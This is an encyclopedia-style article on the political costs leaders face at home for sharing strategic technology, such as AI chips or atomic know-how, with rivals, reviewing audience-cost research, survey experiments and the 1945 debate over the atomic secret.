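# Domestic political backlash against sharing strategic technology with adversaries

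## How leaders pay at home for sharing technology with a rival

Governments sometimes let a rival state have technology that matters to military strength by approving a sale, licensing a manufacturing process or building something jointly. They usually expect money, information or restraint in return. Voters, legislators and political opponents often accuse the leader of giving away an advantage, and the leader can then lose support, face an investigation or see the deal forbidden by law. In the United States, such disputes range from the 1945 argument over the secret of the atomic bomb to the 2026 fight over Nvidia's sales of AI chips to China.

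Fear of a backlash at home can also stop leaders from sharing a technology even when they believe it would make the country safer or richer. They would be blamed personally and quickly, while the benefits of a good deal are spread across the country and often take longer to appear. Political scientists have mostly studied this kind of problem in military crises, where a leader threatens force and then backs down, and only some of their findings apply to technology.

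### Strategic technology and the forms of sharing

Strategic technology is technology that could shift military or economic power between states, such as nuclear weapons, rockets or advanced AI chips. Much of it is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A rocket that launches a communications satellite has a lot in common with one that carries a warhead, and chips that train a commercial chatbot can also train military systems. Dual-use goods are hard to argue about because supporters who call a shipment ordinary trade and critics who call it help for the rival's armed forces can both be telling the truth.

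Sharing here means any deliberate transfer to a rival, which excludes theft and smuggling. What the rival gets depends on the form of the transfer. A buyer of finished goods can use them but cannot necessarily make more, and the seller can cut off later deliveries. A manufacturing licence gives the rival the ability to produce the goods, which nobody can take back. Exchanges of scientific or safety data may involve no hardware. In a joint project, engineers from both countries work on the same system and learn things from each other that are hard to list in advance. Pooling AI development, in which rival states build advanced AI together or give each other access to their models, methods or computing power, would belong with joint projects, the most open-ended form of sharing.

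Many of these transfers need an export licence, which is government permission to send controlled products or knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department licenses most dual-use goods and the State Department licenses arms, and either can refuse a licence or attach conditions. Because the sale then depends on a government decision, opponents can blame the president for it.

### Audience costs and concession costs

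The best-known account of how foreign policy loses a leader support at home concerns threats. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give way. At every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down loses support at home, and this loss, called an audience cost, grows as the public confrontation continues.

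In Fearon's model, the political damage a leader would suffer at home for retreating is useful because it makes the leader's threats more believable. A leader with nothing to lose by retreating can bluff freely, so the other side learns little from the threat. Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience, typically a democracy, is always less likely to back down.

Sharing technology rarely fits this pattern, because a president who approves a chip sale has usually not threatened the buyer beforehand. The support the president loses for giving a rival something of value is a concession cost. Fearon's own article allows for such costs. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, quote the passage in which he separates the "domestic and international price for conceding the issues at stake" from any extra costs the crisis itself creates. The price of conceding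 is the same whenever the leader concedes. The extra costs include audience costs, the physical costs of the crisis and the risk of accidental war.

Some scholars use "audience cost" loosely for any public anger at a weak foreign policy. Snyder and Borghard are right to object, because audience costs and concession costs call for different remedies. A leader can avoid an audience cost by not making the threat. A concession cost comes with the deal, and the leader can reduce it only by changing what the rival gets, what the country receives in return or how the public sees the exchange. A leader can incur both at once, for example by publicly banning a sale as a danger to national security and then allowing it.

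Some evidence suggests that the public punishes leaders more for the concession itself than for breaking their word. Snyder and Borghard examined crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any leaders who had been punished at home for empty threats. Publics cared more about the substance of a policy than about whether leaders kept their word, and no public with dovish (conciliatory) views punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. The few apparent cases of punishment arose where the public was already hawkish (in favor of toughness), and there anger at the broken threat was hard to distinguish from anger at the policy. If the same holds for sharing technology, a leader's earlier statements should matter less than what the rival receives and how much the public already distrusts that rival. These crises carried a risk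 of war, though, and a licensing decision may draw far less attention.

Survey experiments find larger penalties than the historical cases do. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck 2011) found that the penalty for backing down can grow so large that a president would sometimes rather fight a war he will not win.

*The accountability of politicians in international crises* (Ashworth and Ramsay 2022) offers a reason why sensible voters would punish a leader who backs down, even though a bluff is sometimes good strategy and a concession sometimes secures a good deal. It treats the question as one of how voters can control a leader who acts on their behalf. In the model, two countries divide a resource. The home leader, who knows more than the voters about the chances of winning a war, can leave the division alone or demand more, and the foreign state then offers a settlement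 or fights. Afterwards the citizen decides whether to keep the leader. Under the rule that serves the citizen best, a leader who opened a crisis and then backed down always has a lower chance of staying in office than one who left things alone. This rule benefits the citizen, who places no value on consistency itself, by discouraging leaders from starting disputes from a weak position.

In one version of the model, the citizen learns that the two sides reached a settlement but not what the terms were. Most voters are in much the same position when they hear that the government has allowed a sale of chips whose capabilities they cannot assess. If they also suspect that leaders gain from such deals in ways the country does not, punishing leaders for any such transfer might serve voters reasonably well, even though it would prevent some good deals. Ashworth and Ramsay do not discuss technology,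 so this extends their argument and is not a finding.

### Bargaining at two tables

A leader who wants to share technology needs an agreement that satisfies both the rival and the home audience. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) calls this a two-level game. The leader faces foreign leaders at an international table, and party and parliamentary figures, government agencies, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers at a domestic one. A move that makes sense at one table may be a serious mistake at the other.

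Putnam divides international negotiation into bargaining between the negotiators and ratification at home. He uses "ratification" for any formal or informal process on which approval or implementation depends, such as the two-thirds vote that a treaty needs in the US Senate. Each side has a win-set, the set of all agreements that its home audience would accept in a yes-or-no decision. The decision is yes-or-no because neither side can amend the text at home without reopening the talks. A deal is possible only where the two win-sets overlap.

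Suppose two governments are negotiating over how many advanced chips one will sell the other each year. The buyer will not sign for fewer than 40,000, and the seller's legislature will tolerate at most 70,000, so they can agree on any number in between. Then a spying scandal lowers the legislature's limit to 50,000. A deal is still possible, and the seller's negotiator can now hold out for a smaller number by truthfully saying that the legislature would reject more. If the scandal lowers the limit to 30,000, no deal is possible, even if both leaders want one.

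Domestic opposition can therefore help a negotiator up to a point. During the Panama Canal treaty talks, as Putnam recounts, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the text would have to satisfy at least sixty-seven senators. But such opposition also makes a leader's promises less credible. Putnam calls it involuntary defection when a leader means to keep a promise but cannot because the home audience refuses. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for instance, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule, but Congress never ratified the change. A rival that expects this to happen to a technology deal has reason to demand early delivery or to offer little in return for a promise.

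One of Putnam's examples involves a transfer of weapons to an adversary. In the mid-1980s the American and Iranian governments both seem to have favoured an arms-for-hostages deal, but the negotiations collapsed as soon as they became public. Exposure alone, without any vote, made the deal subject to informal ratification, which it could not obtain.

Domestic groups can also help a deal succeed. Putnam's main case is the 1978 Bonn economic summit, where West Germany, Japan and the United States each promised policies the others had asked for. He argues that they could agree only because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy it was being asked to adopt. Commercial sales usually have similar support, since the exporting firms stand to profit and will lobby for the licence. A joint project between governments may have only the support of scientists and diplomats.

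Ratification does not require democracy. Putnam notes that the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty in 1930. The rival's leader also has to negotiate at home, with people who may dislike depending on foreign technology, or sharing their own, as much as their counterparts do.

### Who can punish, and how

Few voters follow export licensing. They usually hear of a transfer from someone with a reason to object, so the first people to punish a leader tend to be much closer to the decision than voters are.

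Officials who argued against sharing the technology and lost can leak the details for the press to publish. The opposition party can then present a technical matter as evidence of weakness or corruption. Legislators, sometimes from the leader's own party, can hold hearings, demand documents, open an investigation, pass a new restriction or refuse to fund a joint project. Voters can stop approving of the leader and vote for someone else at the next election. A president who cannot run again may care little about losing votes but still be vulnerable to the other penalties, because an investigation or a spending ban can wreck other parts of the programme.

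Congress often puts new restrictions in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly bill that sets defence policy and authorises military spending. Because Congress has passed one every year since the early 1960s, members attach measures to it that might never pass alone. A president who dislikes one of these measures must either accept it or veto the whole bill.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco found in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* that a free press can strongly increase audience costs, the penalties leaders face at home for backing down in a crisis. They estimated these costs for each country using monthly records of military disputes between 1993 and 2007. They inferred the costs from how states behaved and did not measure leaders' approval.

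More surprisingly, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco found that having an established rival lowered the political penalty, so much that democracies with rivals were, on average, roughly level with autocracies that have legal provisions for removing the executive, such as China. They suggest that voters may give leaders some leeway in disputes with rivals. It would be rash to expect the same leeway for sharing technology, because a voter can forgive a leader for backing down from a clash with a dangerous state and still object to making that state stronger.

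Leaders can try to hide a concession from the public. Baum (2004) argued in *Going Private* that US presidents often conduct foreign policy out of public view when the strategic stakes are modest, even though they give up the credibility that a public stand would bring. Secrecy makes a backlash less likely, but it probably also makes the backlash worse if it comes, since opponents can then attack the concealment as well as the deal.

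### Why recorded backlash understates the constraint

A simple formula, offered purely as an illustration, captures the leader's choice. Let B be the benefit the leader sees in sharing, p the chance of a backlash and C what the backlash would cost. The leader shares only if

B > p × C.

B and C can be compared if both are measured in points of approval. B is then the number of points the leader would give up to get the deal. Five hypothetical leaders each value a deal at 5 points and face a 50 per cent chance of a backlash. They differ only in how many points they would lose in a backlash.

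| Leader | C, cost of a backlash | p × C, expected cost | Shares when B = 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| C | 9 | 4.5 | Yes |
| D | 15 | 7.5 | No |
| E | 30 | 15 | No |

A historian can observe backlash only against the three leaders who shared technology. They lost an average of 5 points, but the average would have been 12 if all five leaders had shared. The two with the most to lose did not share, so the record shows no scandal for them, and a reader could easily conclude that sharing does leaders little political harm.

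The same distortion affects the frequency of backlash. Suppose instead that every leader would lose 10 points in a backlash, but that its probability is 10, 20, 30, 60 and 80 per cent for the five leaders. With B still at 5, a leader shares only if the probability is below 50 per cent. On average, backlash then follows 20 per cent of the deals that go ahead, compared with 40 per cent if all five leaders had shared.

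Researchers can see an audience cost only when a leader incurs one, but leaders choose their actions with that cost in mind. Schultz (2001), in *Looking for Audience Costs*, analyzed this selection problem for threats in crises. Using a formal model and simulations, Schultz showed that tests based on observed cases understate both the average audience cost and the difference between democracies and other regimes. Fearon (2002) described a related distortion in the study of deterrence. Because states choose which disputes to enter, the threats that defenders issue after a challenge tend to fail, within a sample of crises, in the cases where they are relatively most credible.

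The formula leaves out a lot. Leaders misjudge p and C, which is one reason large backlashes happen. Some leaders value a deal so highly that they accept a severe penalty. Many others trim the deal instead of refusing it or sharing everything, selling an older model or adding inspections until the expected penalty falls below the benefit. The record then shows a mild reaction to the trimmed deal, which gives little evidence of how the public would have received the original one.

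Another bias has the opposite effect, because scandals lead to hearings, reports and books, while licences that nobody noticed are recorded only in government files. Anyone who studies only the famous disputes will overestimate how often sharing ends badly, while still underestimating the backlash that the most vulnerable leaders would have faced if they had shared technology.

The selection problem does not make every refusal evidence of domestic pressure, since a leader may refuse because the deal is bad. To get around the problem, Schultz suggested tracing individual decisions through the historical record and looking for signs that leaders anticipated punishment. Snyder and Borghard did this for threats and found little, which counts against the idea that large hidden audience costs shaped those crises. For technology, useful evidence would include advisers' warnings about Congress, deals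 that negotiators agreed to and then dropped, and terms that narrowed between the first proposal and the signature.

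## Experiments on how voters judge concessions to a rival

The historical record contains only the concessions that leaders dared to make, but in a survey experiment the researcher decides who concedes. Each respondent reads one randomly assigned version of a short story about an invented president, then rates the president. Because the assignment is random, a large gap in approval between groups must come from the difference between the stories they read.

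Most of these experiments are about threats of force. Fewer are about leaders who offer a rival something in the hope of better relations, which is closer to sharing technology.

### Threats and broken promises

Many later researchers have built on an experiment that Michael Tomz published in 2007 and described in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz, 2009). A nationally representative sample of 1,127 American adults read about a country that invaded its neighbour. Half read that the US president stayed out of the conflict, and the other half read that the president made a threat but did not carry it out. The invader won in both versions. Of those who read about the empty threat, 49 per cent disapproved of the president, compared with 33 per cent of those who read that the president stayed out. The difference of 16 percentage points is Tomz's estimate of the audience cost.

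People who disapproved of a president who backed down might have disliked the failure to carry out the threat or the threat itself. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated these reactions by adding a scenario in which the president makes the threat and then fights. Voters are punishing belligerence if they rate this president below one who stays out, and inconsistency if they rate a president who backs down below one who fights.

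In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues asked whether voters also punish a president who breaks a promise to stay out of a war. In 2014 they recruited 2,226 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Its users are younger and better educated than Americans overall. The table gives the percentage who approved of each president.

| What the president said at first | Did not send troops | Sent troops |
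|---|---|---|
| The US will stay out | 51 | 41 |
| The US will send troops if the attack continues | 29 | 53 |

The president lost 22 points for backing down from the threat and 12 for breaking the promise to stay out. Levy and colleagues suggest that respondents may have taken the promise to mean "for now", or assumed that a president who later sent troops had learned something new.

The same figures allow a version of Kertzer and Brutger's comparison. Respondents approved about equally of the president who threatened and fought and the one who stayed out, so on average belligerence did not lower approval, and inconsistency explains the whole penalty. But an average can hide opposite reactions, since hawkish voters may reward a threat that dovish voters dislike.

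The penalty disappeared among respondents who read that the president had changed course after receiving new information and that military experts agreed with the decision. With that explanation, 65 per cent approved of backing down, 14 points more than approved of staying out from the start. Approval of the president who broke the promise to stay out rose to 51 per cent, almost the same as for the president who had threatened force and used it.

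A president who calls a technology too dangerous to sell and later approves the sale is in a similar position to one who backs down from a threat. These results suggest it would help such a president to point to something that has changed, such as evidence that the rival can already make an equivalent product. But the respondents read the new information as undisputed fact, and opponents in a real licensing dispute would challenge it.

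### Why hawks can concede more cheaply

Richard Nixon had been a prominent anti-communist for decades when he opened relations with China, and the saying "only Nixon could go to China" means that hawks can make peace more easily than doves. The usual explanation is that a president knows far more than voters do about whether a concession is wise. When a dove makes one, voters cannot easily tell whether the facts called for it or the president just likes conciliation. A hawk normally dislikes conciliation, so a hawk's concession is better evidence that the policy serves the country.

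Voters can have more reason to trust a concession from a hawk than one from a dove, even when the terms are identical. Suppose, as an invented example, that concessions to a certain rival are wise half the time. A hawk would make 60 per cent of the wise ones and 5 per cent of the unwise ones, while a dove would make 95 per cent of the wise ones and 50 per cent of the unwise ones. A voter who knows only this and sees a hawk concede should conclude that the concession is wise with a probability of 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05), or about 92 per cent. If a dove concedes on the same terms, the probability is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50), or about 66 per cent.

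In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) ran survey experiments that varied the president's reputation. They found that hawks are better placed domestically than doves to begin reconciliation with an enemy.

A fair test has to allow for the possibility that voters simply prefer one type of president. Blair and Schwartz (2021), in *The Gendered Peace Premium*, who modelled their own experiments closely on those of Mattes and Weeks, write the prediction as a comparison of two changes. With D for the level of disapproval, hawks have an advantage if

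D(dove concedes) − D(dove holds firm) > D(hawk concedes) − D(hawk holds firm).

In Blair and Schwartz's story, set in 2027, the United States and China are equally strong and both have thousands of troops in the Arctic. The president either keeps the American forces there or withdraws a third of them and cancels planned exercises. One of the two experiments specified whether the president was a hawk or a dove and reproduced the hawk's advantage.

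Blair and Schwartz mainly tested whether voters treat female leaders as they treat doves, because of the stereotype that women favour peace. In a representative sample of 892 Americans who read nothing about the president's reputation, the penalty for conciliation was 11.5 to 14.5 points larger for a female president than for a male one. When the story stated the president's reputation, the extra penalty was 9 to 14 points and came only from respondents who supported the other party. Voters thus seem to look for any clue to what a leader would have wanted anyway, and to discount a concession that fits it.

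Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) applied the argument to arms control. Blair and Schwartz summarise them as showing that doves may need to offer a "ratification premium" to get an agreement approved. Arms control is a closer parallel to technology sharing than troop withdrawals are, because it deals with military hardware and often needs legislators' consent. For a technology deal, the premium might be a new weapons programme or tighter controls on another product, which the president offers to win over sceptical members of Congress. A dove could still get the deal, but the premium would make some deals not worth having.

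The hawk's advantage is probably smaller outside experiments, where voters don't get a one-sentence description of the president's views. Blair and Schwartz cite a 2014 YouGov poll on Hillary Clinton, who had by then been a senator and secretary of state. About a third of Americans thought she was a hawk, a third thought she was a dove, and a third were unsure.

### Proposing a compromise

Leaders often give a rival part of what it wants in return for something, as they would in most technology deals. *The Power of Compromise* (Brutger 2020) reports four experiments on how voters react to such compromises, two with Mechanical Turk users (604 and 1,204 people) and two with national samples (613 and 543).

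In the main comparison, the president threatens an invader and does not follow through. In one version, the president stands by while the invader takes 20 per cent of the disputed territory. In the other, all sides agree to a settlement that gives the invader the same 20 per cent. Approval was 14.9 points higher for the settlement in the first experiment and 14.4 points higher in the second.

Brutger also varied who proposed the settlement. Approval was highest when the American president had proposed it and the respondent belonged to the president's party. *The Power of Compromise* concludes that leaders can reduce or even eliminate the domestic backlash against a compromise by proposing it themselves. This seems to be partly because people think a settlement does less damage to the president's reputation when the president proposes it. That belief accounted for 58 per cent of the gain in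 approval in the second experiment, though this share overlaps with those of other explanations because Brutger tested each one separately.

One experiment described an economic dispute in which a company from a neighbouring country claims 15 billion dollars from the United States after the government refuses it a permit, and the two sides settle for a fifth of the sum. Brutger reports that the results for compromise held in both security and economic disputes, which gives some reason to expect them to apply to commercial technology. However, respondents had no reason to regard the company as an enemy.

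Party matters less consistently. Liberals liked compromise more than conservatives did, and Brutger concludes that Republican presidents therefore have more room to negotiate. The approval figures only partly support this. In the second experiment, compromise raised approval of a Republican president by 18.5 points and of a Democratic one by 10.2, but in the first, the Democrat gained slightly more, 16.5 points against 13.4.

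*Is There a Trump Effect?*, by Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, reports an experiment run between the 2016 election and Donald Trump's inauguration. The story used in the experiment named the president as Trump, Barack Obama or "The President". Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for backing down from a threat, even in a bitterly divided period. Both Trump and Obama could reduce the punishment by saying that backing down was in America's interest, and even Democrats accepted this reason from Trump. A president with a plausible public reason may therefore have less to fear from opposition voters than from opposition politicians.

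### How the rival's public reads the gesture

A deal also has to win acceptance in the other country, where a leader's hawkish reputation can do harm. In *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, Mattes and Weeks (2022) reversed their earlier design and asked Americans whether the United States should close some of its military bases in the Arctic after a Russian leader closed some of Russia's. The United States was the stronger power in the region in one study (2,186 respondents), and Russia was stronger in the other (2,389 respondents).

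| Stronger in the Arctic at the start | Russian gesture | Support for closing US bases | Added support if the Russian leader is a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Closes 1 of 7 bases | 37% | 16 points |
| United States | Closes 5 of 7 bases | 45% | 12 points |
| Russia | Closes 1 of 9 bases | 18% | 3 points (not statistically significant) |
| Russia | Closes 7 of 9 bases | 44% | 6 points |

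In both studies, Americans were 31 points more likely to believe that a Russian leader wanted peace after the smaller gesture if the leader was a dove rather than a hawk. The gap did not shrink significantly when the concession was larger, though Mattes and Weeks had expected that a hawk could close it that way. The reputation that lets a hawk make a concession at home thus also leads the rival's public to suspect a trick. Mattes and Weeks suggest that the best pairing may be a hawk in the country where domestic resistance is stronger and a dove in the other, as with Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev at the end of the Cold War.

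The third row of the table is the most relevant to technology. When Russia would have remained stronger after its gesture, hardly anyone wanted to reciprocate, and believing that the Russian leader was sincere made little difference. Support for reciprocating more than doubled when the gesture would have put the United States ahead. If people judge technology the same way, they may tolerate sharing that preserves their country's lead but will resist sharing when their country is behind, however trustworthy the partner seems. This would make any deal between rivals difficult, since only one of them can be ahead.

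### The historians' objections

Like Snyder and Borghard, Trachtenberg (2012), in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis*, found little sign that leaders in past crises had suffered politically at home for making empty threats. One of the cases is the Agadir crisis of 1911, which Fearon had used as a prominent example of leaders creating audience costs.

Germany had sent a gunboat to the Moroccan port of Agadir, challenging France's position there. David Lloyd George, a senior British minister, warned publicly that Britain would not stand aside and be humiliated. Brutger writes that the press embraced the speech and public opinion became fiercely nationalistic. By September the government had nevertheless softened its position, and Germany accepted French control of Morocco in return for land in the Congo. The retreat did not hurt the British government politically. Trachtenberg believes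 that refusing to soften would have. Brutger agrees and adds that the compromise itself protected the government.

The main reply to the historians is Schultz's selection problem, which matters only if leaders expect punishment. To test whether they do, Tomz and three students interviewed British members of Parliament in 2006 and gave 47 of them a story like the one American voters had read. Of the 27 who read about an empty threat, 59 per cent thought most British voters would disapprove of the prime minister, compared with 15 per cent of the 20 who read about a prime minister who stayed out. The groups are tiny, but the 44-point gap is too large to be due to chance. Politicians may even overestimate public disapproval, since fewer than half of Tomz's American respondents disapproved of the empty threat.

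Brutger's point that audience costs are easiest to find in experiments favours the historians. Respondents read about the threat and the retreat within minutes of each other and hear no competing account of either. Experiments therefore probably overstate the penalty, while the historical record may understate it. The true figure likely lies between the two, but nobody has a good way to estimate it.

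Historians have also questioned whether rivals notice these costs. Fearon's argument depends on the opponent seeing that a leader cannot easily retreat, but Trachtenberg found that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave little thought to American domestic politics during the Cuban missile crisis. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested this in a survey of 1,404 Americans in October 2025. Respondents read about a foreign country in dispute with the United States over an American military base. When that country's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, the share who thought the leader's own people approved was 28.6 percentage points lower than when the leader made no threat. The drop was about the same for dictators and elected leaders.

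Ordinary people can therefore work out that a foreign leader has lost face at home, at least when prompted by a survey. Khrushchev may have been just as able to work this out but given it little weight.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimated audience costs from dispute records rather than from historical judgement or surveys. In their model, which covers 179 pairs of countries, a country incurs an audience cost whenever it backs down from a dispute and its opponent does not. The method allowed for publics rewarding a retreat, but the estimate for every country was a penalty. In 81 per cent of cases, higher audience costs made a country more willing to start disputes, apparently because its opponents were more likely to give way.

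This is useful support for the experiments, but only if governments behaved roughly as the model assumes. More importantly for technology sharing, a country at peace faces no political penalty in this model, so by definition a licence granted in an ordinary year would bring none.

### From troops to technology

No published experiment seems to have measured how voters judge a president who shares strategic technology with a rival, whether by sale, license or other means, while randomly varying the terms of the deal. The existing studies cover invasions, military bases and one lawsuit, so how far their results apply to technology sharing depends on what caused each result.

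The hawk's advantage should carry over fairly well to technology sharing. It arises because voters cannot judge a concession for themselves and look to the leader's character instead, and most people know even less about chip performance or rocket engineering than about troop numbers. The importance of staying ahead should also carry over, perhaps more strongly, since opponents of a technology transfer usually argue that the rival will catch up.

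Brutger's findings are harder to apply. The settlement in his experiment ended a dispute, so respondents could see what the country received. A joint safety project might offer something comparable. With a commercial sale, the most visible return is the exporter's profit, and critics can say the president gave up a national advantage to benefit a company.

The size of the penalties is the finding that transfers least well to real politics. Every respondent in these studies had to read about the president's decision, whereas most voters never hear about an export licence. The experimental figures are therefore likely to be much too high for a routine sale. They may be too low for a transfer that becomes a scandal, because no respondent saw months of hearings or a campaign advertisement about the deal.

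Military gestures are also easier to undo than a transfer of know-how. A president who has closed a base can reopen it if the rival cheats, and voters may forgive the gesture for that reason. Any damage from shared technology may appear years later in a new missile or other weapon, when voters already know how the bargain turned out. These experiments recorded opinions within minutes of the decision, so they offer almost no guide to how harshly voters would judge the decision years later.

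## The atomic secret and the McMahon Act, 1945–1946

In September 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. President Harry Truman had to decide what, if anything, to tell about them to the Soviet Union, a wartime ally that many in his government already distrusted. He never gave Moscow any atomic technology, but the possibility of sharing it set off a dispute in Washington. Within a year Congress had passed a law that cut off even Britain and Canada, which had helped build the bomb.

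### Stimson's proposal

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had supervised the bomb project. On 11 September, in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he proposed making an offer directly to Moscow.

The United States would first consult Britain. It would then offer to stop making and improving atomic bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. It might also lock away the bombs it already had if all three governments promised never to use one in war unless the other two agreed. The three could also agree to exchange later discoveries about commercial and humanitarian uses of atomic energy.

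Stimson expected the Soviet Union to learn to produce bombs within four to twenty years. He thought the exact date mattered much less than whether the Soviets were willing partners by then. He warned that if American diplomats kept negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet leaders would become more suspicious and work harder to build their own. He admitted that his plan gambled on Soviet good faith and might let them start production a little sooner.

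Stimson had changed his mind since July, when he doubted that the United States could safely share the discovery until the Soviet government put its proposed constitution into effect, with the personal freedoms it promised. By September he believed that demanding such reforms would cause enough resentment to make them less likely.

James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, opposed any cooperation with Moscow on atomic energy. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, Byrnes expected the bomb to make Soviet leaders easier to deal with.

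### The cabinet meeting of 21 September

Stimson put his case to the cabinet on his last day in office, while Byrnes was in London. The brief notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945) record his argument that the country had no secret to give away, because the secret would give itself away. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, agreed and saw no alternative.

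Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson led the opposition. He asked whether the United States would be giving everything and receiving nothing, and said that a government ready to share the bomb should, for consistency, share all its other weapons too. He also recalled that the country had once scrapped its navy and then slept until Japan attacked. Attorney General Tom Clark agreed and wanted to keep carrying "a big stick".

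Truman then said he was thinking only of exchanging scientific knowledge and did not intend to give away industrial knowledge. But Clinton Anderson, the Agriculture Secretary, spoke later and still wanted to keep the secret of the bomb.

The notes suggest a friendlier reception than the unenthusiastic one OSTI describes. Six speakers agreed with Stimson outright and three opposed him. Julius Krug, who ran the War Production Board, also agreed but proposed waiting six months to let tempers cool, and two others supported the delay. But the notes give most speakers only a line or two, so some who "agreed with Stimson" may have accepted only his point that the secret would not last. Navy Secretary James Forrestal took no clear side in the notes. According to OSTI, he thought the bomb belonged to the American people and that nobody should give it away without their approval.

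Truman asked those present to send him their views in writing. In a memorandum in the President's Secretary's Files, Acheson called secrecy futile and dangerous because the theory behind the bomb was already widely known. He recommended international controls instead. Interior Secretary Harold Ickes went further in another memorandum from the same files. He wanted a general exchange of scientific information with Britain, Canada, the Soviet Union and other countries, and wanted the United States to renounce the use of atomic weapons.

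Robert Patterson, who was about to succeed Stimson at the War Department, supported the plan in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. He noted that it did not involve revealing the secret procedures for producing bombs as weapons.

### The leak

The next day, the *New York Times* reported that Henry Wallace, the Commerce Secretary, had proposed revealing the secret of the atomic bomb to Russia. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Bomb Secret* relayed the report to readers in New Zealand. Time's *Armaments the Unmentionable* said that Wallace and others had wanted to make the bomb available to the United Nations. Neither account resembles the cabinet notes, in which Wallace asked whether to follow "the line of bitterness" or the line of peace and said that nobody could restrain science.

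Misattributing Stimson's plan to Wallace probably did as much harm as misreporting its contents. Stimson was an elderly Republican who had run the War Department throughout the war. Wallace, a former vice president, was on the left of the Democratic Party and favoured friendship with Moscow. In modern experiments, voters trust a concession more when a hawk makes it, but the leak made Stimson's plan look like a dove's. Nobody can say how the public would have received the plan under Stimson's name.

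Opponents quoted in the report argued that the Soviet Union would take so long to build a bomb that Britain and the United States would find an "antidote" first. Even Andrew McNaughton, a Canadian general and scientist, said that defences against the bomb were "already clearly in sight", according to Time's *International Heads Up*.

Five days after the leak, Senator Kenneth McKellar wrote to Truman, warning that giving "the formula for this weapon" to any other nation would invite it to prepare for another world war (McKellar, 1945). His objection covered Britain and Canada as well as the Soviet Union. McKellar had attended the cabinet meeting where Truman said that only scientific knowledge was involved, so better information alone would probably not have ended the confusion.

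### What "the secret" meant

There was no single formula for the bomb. To build an atomic bomb, a country had to understand nuclear fission, build factories to make enriched uranium or plutonium, and design a working weapon. Physicists had published the basic science of fission before the war, and in August 1945 the US government released a general account of the project, the Smyth Report.

According to State Department notes of a meeting on 23 October, one participant reported that the scientists all expected the secret of the bomb's construction to last only five to fifteen years. He said the only real problem for another country was industrial capacity.

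Exchanging scientific knowledge might have saved Soviet physicists some time, but it would not have given them a factory or a weapon design. Senators, journalists and pollsters nevertheless used "the secret" to refer to all three. The phrase implied that Truman could only keep the secret or give it away, so exchanging laboratory findings sounded like handing over the weapon.

Stimson shared the blame for this with the plan's critics. In the letter accompanying his memorandum, he wrote of "sharing the atomic bomb with Russia". Science and industry were also harder to separate than Truman implied. Abe Fortas, the Under Secretary of the Interior, told the cabinet that the secret of the bomb would not last long once industry began to use atomic energy. A sceptic could reasonably doubt that an exchange would stay limited to science for long.

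### What the public and Congress thought

In the best-known poll question of the period, Gallup asked Americans whether the new United Nations Security Council should control "the secret of making atomic bombs" or the United States should "keep this secret to itself". In September, 73 per cent wanted the United States to keep it and 14 per cent chose the Security Council. The table compares the October result with those of other questions asked by Gallup and the National Opinion Research Center (NORC), an academic polling organisation.

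| Pollster and month, 1945 | Choice offered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, October | The UN Security Council should control the secret, or the US should keep it | UN 17%, US 71%, no opinion 12% |
| Gallup, October | The US can keep the secret, or other nations will develop the bomb | Can keep it 22%, others will develop it 65%, no opinion 13% |
| NORC, November | For its defence, the US should rely more on making better atomic bombs than anyone else, or on a world organisation that prevents their use | Own bombs 43%, world organisation 48%, undecided 9% |
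| NORC, December | If the UN tries to prevent the use of atomic bombs, it should hold them for a world police force, or ban every country from making them and enforce the ban | Police force 31%, ban 54%, undecided 15% |

If Gallup put both its questions to the same people, at least 49 per cent wanted to keep the secret but did not say that the country could keep it. Those positions can be consistent, since a temporary lead may still be worth having.

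In the November question, which left out the word "secret", slightly more people preferred international control than preferred American superiority. The two questions were not equivalent, because a system to prevent the use of the bomb need not involve handing anything over. But such a system was much closer to what Stimson had proposed, so his actual plan might have had far more support than the version in the newspapers, although neither NORC question mentioned the Soviet Union.

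Members of Congress were more opposed to sharing atomic secrets than the public was. According to OSTI, about 70 per cent of the public and over 90 per cent of the members of Congress questioned in late September objected to sharing them with other nations. OSTI does not give the wording of the question or the number of members who answered, so the congressional figure indicates the direction of opinion better than its exact strength. Still, it suggests that legislators were doing more than following their voters.

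The public was also reluctant to help friendly countries. When Gallup asked in October about lending Russia six billion dollars, 60 per cent disapproved, the same share that disapproved of lending England three to five billion.

Eberhart (1947) described longer interviews from the summer of 1946, which help explain the poll results. Almost everyone had heard of the bomb, but a third of respondents could not say in even the most general terms what the United Nations was for. The rest overwhelmingly opposed letting it control the bomb, and most of them took this to mean giving the secret to foreign countries. Many of the same people had just said that other countries would soon be able to make a bomb.

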